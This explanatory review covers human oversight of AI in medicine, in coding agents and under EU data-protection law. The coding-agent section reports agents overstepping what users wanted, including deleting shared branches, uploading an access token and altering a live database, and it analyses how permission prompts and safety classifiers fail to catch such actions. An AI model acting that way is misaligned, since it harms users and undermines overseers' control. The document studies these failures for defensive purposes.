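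Human oversight failed in a trial with heart sounds. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

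Everyone read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate. The researchers then made it worse after every ten recordings, so that it was right 90% of the time, then 60%, then 50%, then never. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further hint that something had broken.

Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so participants were right only when they contradicted the AI. Those who saw the AI's answer first contradicted it 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had to answer before seeing it.

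The answer-first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so these people had not become worse at listening and must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

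The result is some evidence against the theory that over-reliance comes from not thinking about the case, because these participants had thought about it before they deferred to the AI. But this is one trial with 48 people, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Answering first may still be worth the time if it keeps doctors in practice.

Only six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Hospitals have also had difficulty noticing when a system performs badly. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time,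 much as the Allegheny hotline workers saw one miscalculated score at a time.

### Explanations and warning lights

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested another common proposal, which is for the AI to explain itself so that the doctor can spot bad reasoning. They gave clinicians advice from systematically biased AI models and found that adding explanations did not undo the harm.

Sánchez suggests that this happens partly because many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and they do not reproduce how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping anyone tell whether the prediction is right. The effort of checking matters too. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it, but checking the reasons given for a diagnosis takes much the same work as making the diagnosis.

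In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch had proposed a different safeguard, showing doctors the probability of each output. A June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, supports a version of this. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

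The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so its result doesn't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since a general accuracy figure didn't obviously protect the people listening to heart sounds. A light that changes from case to case gives a busy doctor a reason to look harder at a particular patient. But if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green, and the doctor may check even less than before.

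### Skill loss in Polish colonoscopy

Bainbridge expected people to lose the skills they hand over to a machine. The most direct medical evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

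The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some procedures without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients examined without the AI (22.4%).

This is a before-and-after comparison without random assignment of patients or doctors. As Sánchez notes, the later patients may have been different, or the season or some other trend may explain the fall. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced endoscopist to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A habit of waiting for the marker on the screen would produce the same numbers and might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the study can't distinguish the two.

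In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, using the AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always uses the software could therefore still detect more adenomas than it would without it, even if its doctors get somewhat worse at working unaided. The loss of skill would matter when the system is unavailable. It would also matter for oversight whenever the system misses something, because only the doctor could then find it.

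### The legal cost of disagreeing

Doctors who trust their own reading may still worry about how it will look in court. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, adds that more than 1,300 people took part. In one case, a radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the AI's role varied:

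| What the jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, and the jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In a similar case about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

A radiologist who dismisses an AI alarm faces a jury that knows the AI was right if the alarm was true, but gets no credit if it was false, because there is no lawsuit. Radiologists can avoid the risk by ordering another scan, which the patient and the insurer pay for. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird said of AI that, for radiologists, "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

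The incentive is only to accept the AI's alarms, not everything it produces. A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the AI has not flagged can still order a scan, though these cases did not include that situation. No one has yet shown that doctors order more tests because of AI, and Sánchez classes the idea as an untested hypothesis.

Jurors' judgments may depend on whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a second study, with 282 participants, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound trial, but it may protect the doctor in court even when it doesn't help the patient.

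In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could make the problem worse if they protect doctors who follow bad advice but not those who reject good advice, because doctors would then have one more reason to agree with the AI.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for combining doctors with AI comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to the usual method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a method that used AI.

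The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* explains. The AI also supported the radiologists in finding suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results. The table combines them with the detection and workload figures that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis:

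| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers the radiologists missed.

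Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be chance. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the AI method was no more than 20% worse, and the top of the interval falls just inside that limit.

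Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. That drop accounts for a small part of the extra detections. Most of the rest would presumably have appeared later or never caused harm. Women in the first group would have gained from earlier treatment, while those in the second would have been treated unnecessarily. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

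Even so, this is a large randomised trial with real patients, and its result is much better than the laboratory experiments would suggest. One reason is that the AI made far fewer mistakes than the researchers had planted in those experiments. The division of labour probably helped too, because the AI selected which images got a second reader, and a radiologist could check its marks by looking at the places they pointed to. A low score might still have made the single reader careless, as happened with the missed cancers in the eye-tracking study, but any such effect was too small to cancel the benefits.

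MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

### When the AI alone is better

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) did make that comparison, across 106 experiments from several fields. People working with AI did better than people working alone by a fairly wide margin, which agrees with MASAI. But the review, which Wilson and colleagues cite, also found that adding a person to the AI tended to improve results only where the person alone did better than the AI alone.

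Two of the experiments show the pattern. They used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, and only the task was different:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. In the hotel task, people did barely better than chance, and they seem to have been just as poor at deciding when to overrule the AI.

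The same thing may be happening in medicine with difficult written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on such cases. According to Sánchez, their median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. However, written cases favor the model because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include.

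Some arithmetic shows why a good AI is hard to improve on. In the symbols of the override-rate formula, a doctor adds accuracy only if the errors they correct, *e·d*, outnumber the correct answers they spoil, (1 − *e*)·*f*. The detection rate *d* must therefore be more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as large as *f*, the share of correct answers that they wrongly change:

| AI's error rate | How many times larger *d* must be than *f* |
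|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

If an AI errs 1% of the time, a doctor who catches half of its errors still does net harm by rejecting more than about one in 200 of its correct answers. Participants in the heart-sound trial did net harm even with an AI that erred 10% of the time. Their accuracy in the first block was 81%, below the AI's 90%, so they must have rejected more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

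The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a radiologist who can only add suspicious cases to the AI's list might be worth having even if most of the additions are harmless. The calculation also assumes that the doctor and the AI see the same evidence. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something the software was not given, and can then correct an AI that is more accurate on average than the doctor.

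Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the meta-analysis is too pessimistic about people. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the person and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. An explanation may be useful only to someone who has had the chance to learn when the AI's explanations accompany wrong answers.

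No experiment in the set varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could be responsible. The estimate for feedback with explanations is also uncertain enough to include no benefit. Clinical work offers little feedback of this kind, since a radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years that it was a mistake. The physicians who tested the useless drug heard about each patient immediately and still learned little, though a single recovery is a much noisier signal than a correct answer. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and co-workers of 52 health care studies, which found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

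In breast screening, AI may already be better than a single reader at finding cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on about 116,000 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI found 54% of the cancers, including many that were diagnosed only later, while the first human reader found 44%. The AI was slightly worse at clearing women without cancer, correctly clearing 94.3% of them compared with the reader's 95.2%. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI increased detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%.

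On those figures, asking a radiologist to approve or reject every AI reading could easily lose some of the cancers that the AI had found. The simulation kept a human first reader, who works independently and can catch cancers that the AI misses but can't veto the ones it finds. People were also needed to reset the system's threshold for raising an alarm, because when the researchers ran it on new patients at 12 sites, the images differed too much from the earlier ones. A radiologist could have carefully read every image at one of those sites without learning that the threshold needed resetting.

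## Permission prompts in AI coding tools

A radiologist using AI gets one recommendation per scan, but a programmer using an AI coding agent may get dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day. Nearly all are harmless, so approval fatigue is likely. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested how well people check such requests by showing 1,053 testers one dangerous command each.

### How a coding agent works and why it asks

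A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that can read and change files, run programs and reach the internet. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug. The model replies with a request to use a tool. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step. One session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

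Many of the steps are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. The agent runs them with the user's own privileges, so it can delete anything the user can. To prevent accidents, the harness can pause before a command and ask the user to allow or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined in April used this kind of approval.

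Checking the finished code is not enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. Agents deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", because the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

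Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. In its newer "auto mode", a second language model called the classifier reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's reasons for it, so a persuasive explanation from the agent cannot affect its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user.

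### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

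The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding the tester to the classifier would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

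Most of the commands the testers stopped were ones the classifier also blocked. They stopped 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 interviews with a survey. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

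Some of the fall may have another cause. Testers who approve quickly probably get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the failures, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving quickly from earlier work, found the commands hard to read, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

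### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read each command and a better idea of which ones look out of place. But even if real developers were three times as likely as the testers to catch the dangerous command, they would catch it only about 41% of the time, less than half of the classifier's rate. The testers also had advantages, since the command was clearly dangerous and they knew someone was evaluating them. The classifier is therefore probably better than a typical user, though the gap may be smaller in real work.

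The study doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so it's unclear how much of the 13.6% came from recognising danger rather than refusing at random. The closest comparison is with Claude Code's real users, who reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands equally often, their 17% early in a session reflects some real checking, but their 5% after 50 prompts is barely better than refusing at random, which would make them close to human tokens by then. In Anthropic's March evaluation, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and a wrongly blocked agent can usually try another way.

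Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study while making the classifier the default, and it says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. However, the company appears to trust its own product, as its staff told the developer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode.

Clearly dangerous commands may be an easy test for both classifiers and people. The March evaluation included a harder test of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company wrote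 that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. This advice is consistent with the experiment's results only if such reviews are rare and thorough. A developer who switches the classifier off for an important job and clicks through a hundred prompts may have replaced an 89% check with a 14% one.

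Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is only weak support for the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work they were doing.

### Why people question plans more than commands

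Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The figure leaves out many of the people who like prompts least, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. A high approval rate proves little by itself, but users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse it.

One reason is probably that a plan describes the work in terms of the user's goals, which the user knows better than anyone. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user can spot the first three problems in a plan before any work begins, but seldom in a single command.

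Plans also come at a better time than permission prompts, because the user has just described the task and is waiting for the agent's response. Rejecting a bad plan takes a sentence or two, while accepting it may waste an hour. A permission prompt interrupts a user who has turned to something else, and the agent stops working until they answer. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

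However, the 39% is an override rate, and nobody has planted dangerous steps in plans to measure how many of those steps users would catch. Many rejections may be ordinary revisions, made because the user wants a different design or has thought of something else.

Approving a plan also gives little control over the individual steps. A plan to tidy up old branches may be sensible, but the command that carries it out can still delete the wrong ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

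Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not be as careful when approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who had not (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

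### Prompts that do not show what a command will do

A developer who reads every word of a permission prompt may still not learn what will happen. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A few cases fell into both groups.

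One prompt in the collection was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking command authorises whatever `setup.py` contains. In another example, the researchers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense script with several commands and error checks. A reviewer in this position, like the Cigna doctors who saw only billing codes, would be helped more by different information than by extra time.

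Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so they can't show how often prompts mislead people. They also give little reason to put most of the blame on users, because user review contributed to fewer of the reports than the model's mistakes (168) or weak safeguards in the harness (218).

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better permission prompts help. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so no one could tell from the request alone that the agent had copied the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

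In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
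| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

From the first prompt to the last, the detection rate rose from 45% to 76%, while the false-override rate rose only from 8% to 14%. The gap between the two grew from 37 to 62 percentage points, so the volunteers had become better at telling good requests from bad ones, not just more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. Stating the combined effect worked slightly better than listing the same facts in a log, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

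On average, half the requests these volunteers saw were forbidden, which would help keep them alert. In real work, where almost every request is legitimate, the delays and wrong refusals would be more noticeable. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and a reviewer who wrongly refused 14% of them would block about 14 legitimate actions. Prompts this detailed are practical only if there are few of them.

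### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue their own task, follow the agent's work and judge each request, while the agent produces more than anyone can read. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They may also lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

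They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often treat people's approval as a sign that an AI system has done well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would be even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with people tiring within a session, which a break might reverse. People would lose skill over months, and a break would not restore it. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about skill loss largely on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is plausible, but they do not test it.

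In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of the developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. These ratings are evidence of strain, but they don't show that the developers' ability is declining.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, including:

- **Friction:** Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what their approval assumes.
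- **Grouped decisions:** The agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Software checks whatever requires no judgement.
- **Monitoring:** The organisation tracks whether reviews are getting shorter, and plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A missed error can trigger a break or retraining.
- **Practice and rest:** People regularly do the work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks.
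- **Incentives:** The reviewer is someone who does not benefit from approval and has no output target to meet.

Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. Some of the other proposals are harder to apply. The person who reviews a coding agent's actions is usually the one who wants the task finished, so a separate reviewer would require a second employee. Recording an answer first did not protect the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

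They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. This distinction is fair, but another objection remains. If a classifier catches more than six times as many dangerous commands as a person does, an organisation might do better to improve the classifier than to keep people alert through hundreds of prompts. The remedies make more sense for the few decisions that still require a person.

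### Better prompts, machine review or limits on access

Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

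| How participants controlled the assistant | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants in the second group had fewer routine prompts to distract them, and the model passed all seven unrequested actions to them, yet they blocked no more of these actions than the first group did. Participants in the third group could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

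The simulated day took only a few minutes, too short for much fatigue to develop, and some people may have wanted a lounge pass. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people would handle a destructive command. It does show that when people leave a decision until later, they often approve it.

It also shows why it matters who makes the final decision when a machine does the reviewing. The 89.6% in Anthropic's study holds only if a block from either the tester or the classifier is final. If the classifier had only flagged commands and the testers had made the same decisions, they would have stopped just 137 of the 1,053. A warning would presumably have made the testers more careful, but Yan's participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions that the model passed to them.

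Wang and colleagues argue that humans must stay involved because only the user knows what the user wants. In April 2026 they found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. The overeager actions that Anthropic's classifier missed support their argument, because the classifier mostly misjudged what the user had agreed to. But testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which shows that people often fail to use what they know. Since April 2026, auto mode has become the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

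Limits on what the agent can reach work even when neither a person nor a classifier notices a problem. An agent without the password to the live database can't damage it, however tired the user is. The usual tool is a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands can touch only certain files. An agent can still destroy files inside the sandbox. Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, and some users switch them off because of repeated requests to step outside them.

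Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that deals with some of these problems by making changes reversible. The agent works freely, but its changes remain provisional until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can undo the result. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

In 11 test tasks for Claude Code, an apparently routine command also deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and almost all the tasks succeeded either way.

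The projects were tiny, and a script stood in for the user, so the test does not show whether a real person would notice a harmful change in the final review. YoloFS also can't recall a sent message or restore a database on another computer. But it lets the user judge what a command did instead of guessing what it will do, and make one decision at the end instead of many along the way.

Restricting access is most valuable where damage would be permanent, and a classifier can review the many ordinary actions that remain. Anthropic's current guide recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and it recommends running without checks only in isolated environments. Users can also stay in auto mode and write a rule that makes the agent ask before using a particular tool, such as the one that changes the live system. A developer who gets three of these prompts in a day can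 spend several minutes on each.

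## European law on when human involvement counts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts when organisations can let software make important decisions about people without human involvement. Judges and regulators therefore have to decide how much a person must do for their involvement to count.

### Article 22 and the incentive to add a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although it is worded as a right, the article works as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains.

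The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people must be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic the software used.

These duties depend on the word "solely". An organisation that puts a person between the software and the decision can argue that none of them apply, so even a reviewer who never changes anything could help it avoid them.

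Joint guidelines from European data protection authorities, quoted by the Dutch regulator in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, repeats these criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. But an organisation can easily write a procedure that meets them on paper, and an outsider will find it hard to discover what the reviewers really do.

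### The Uber and Ola rulings

Four Uber drivers raised that problem in the Dutch courts after the company permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a process in which software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two employees on a risk team then made the final decision. Uber instructed them in its protocols to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output.

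Uber won in the district court in 2021. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the judges relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two of its members had to agree before closing an account.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reviewed the same procedure in April 2023 and reached a different result for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced those three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. It concluded that Uber had based the decisions solely on automated processing. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* summarises the court's view of the human reviews in these cases as "only a symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed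 that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible enough.

The written rules were the same for all four drivers, but the court of appeal wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done in each case and counted the lack of it against Uber. Placing the burden on Uber was sensible, since only Uber could have kept the records.

However, an interview is only rough evidence of a real check. An employee could listen to a driver and then confirm the software's finding without reconsidering it, or could study the trip data for an hour without calling anyone. The court did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, so the case does not show how many of the software's errors the risk team caught.

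In the companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers wanted information about the fraud probability score and "earning profile" that Ola gave them, and about how it allocated rides (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). The court treated several processes at Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including ride allocation and fraud scores. Uber was slow to comply with the ruling against it. By October 2023 it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, for failing to give two drivers the required information (WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023)).

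In August 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) says there was a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber plans to appeal and denies ever automating permanent removals. Uber says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

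A nominal reviewer seems cheap compared with a fine of that size for having no reviewer. The fine will improve oversight only if regulators also examine the reviewers' work, as the court of appeal did.

Some decisions are made too often for a person to review each one. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a collective action against Uber that challenges the automated system that decides which rides drivers are offered and what they earn from them. Nobody could consider each ride offer while a passenger waits, so adding a human reviewer would not be a realistic way to comply.

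### SCHUFA and the score as the decision

The software and the human reviewer may also belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

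In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. Article 22 applies if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

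The judges were concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates them. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. The ruling does not outlaw credit scores, since one of the exceptions to Article 22 may apply, but SCHUFA can no longer avoid the article by pointing to the bank employee's involvement.

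The two courts looked at different evidence:

| | Uber appeal | SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|
| What mattered | What staff did before closing each account | How strongly lenders relied on the score |
| Evidence | An interview with one driver, and no proof of a real review for the other three | A low score nearly always led to a refusal |
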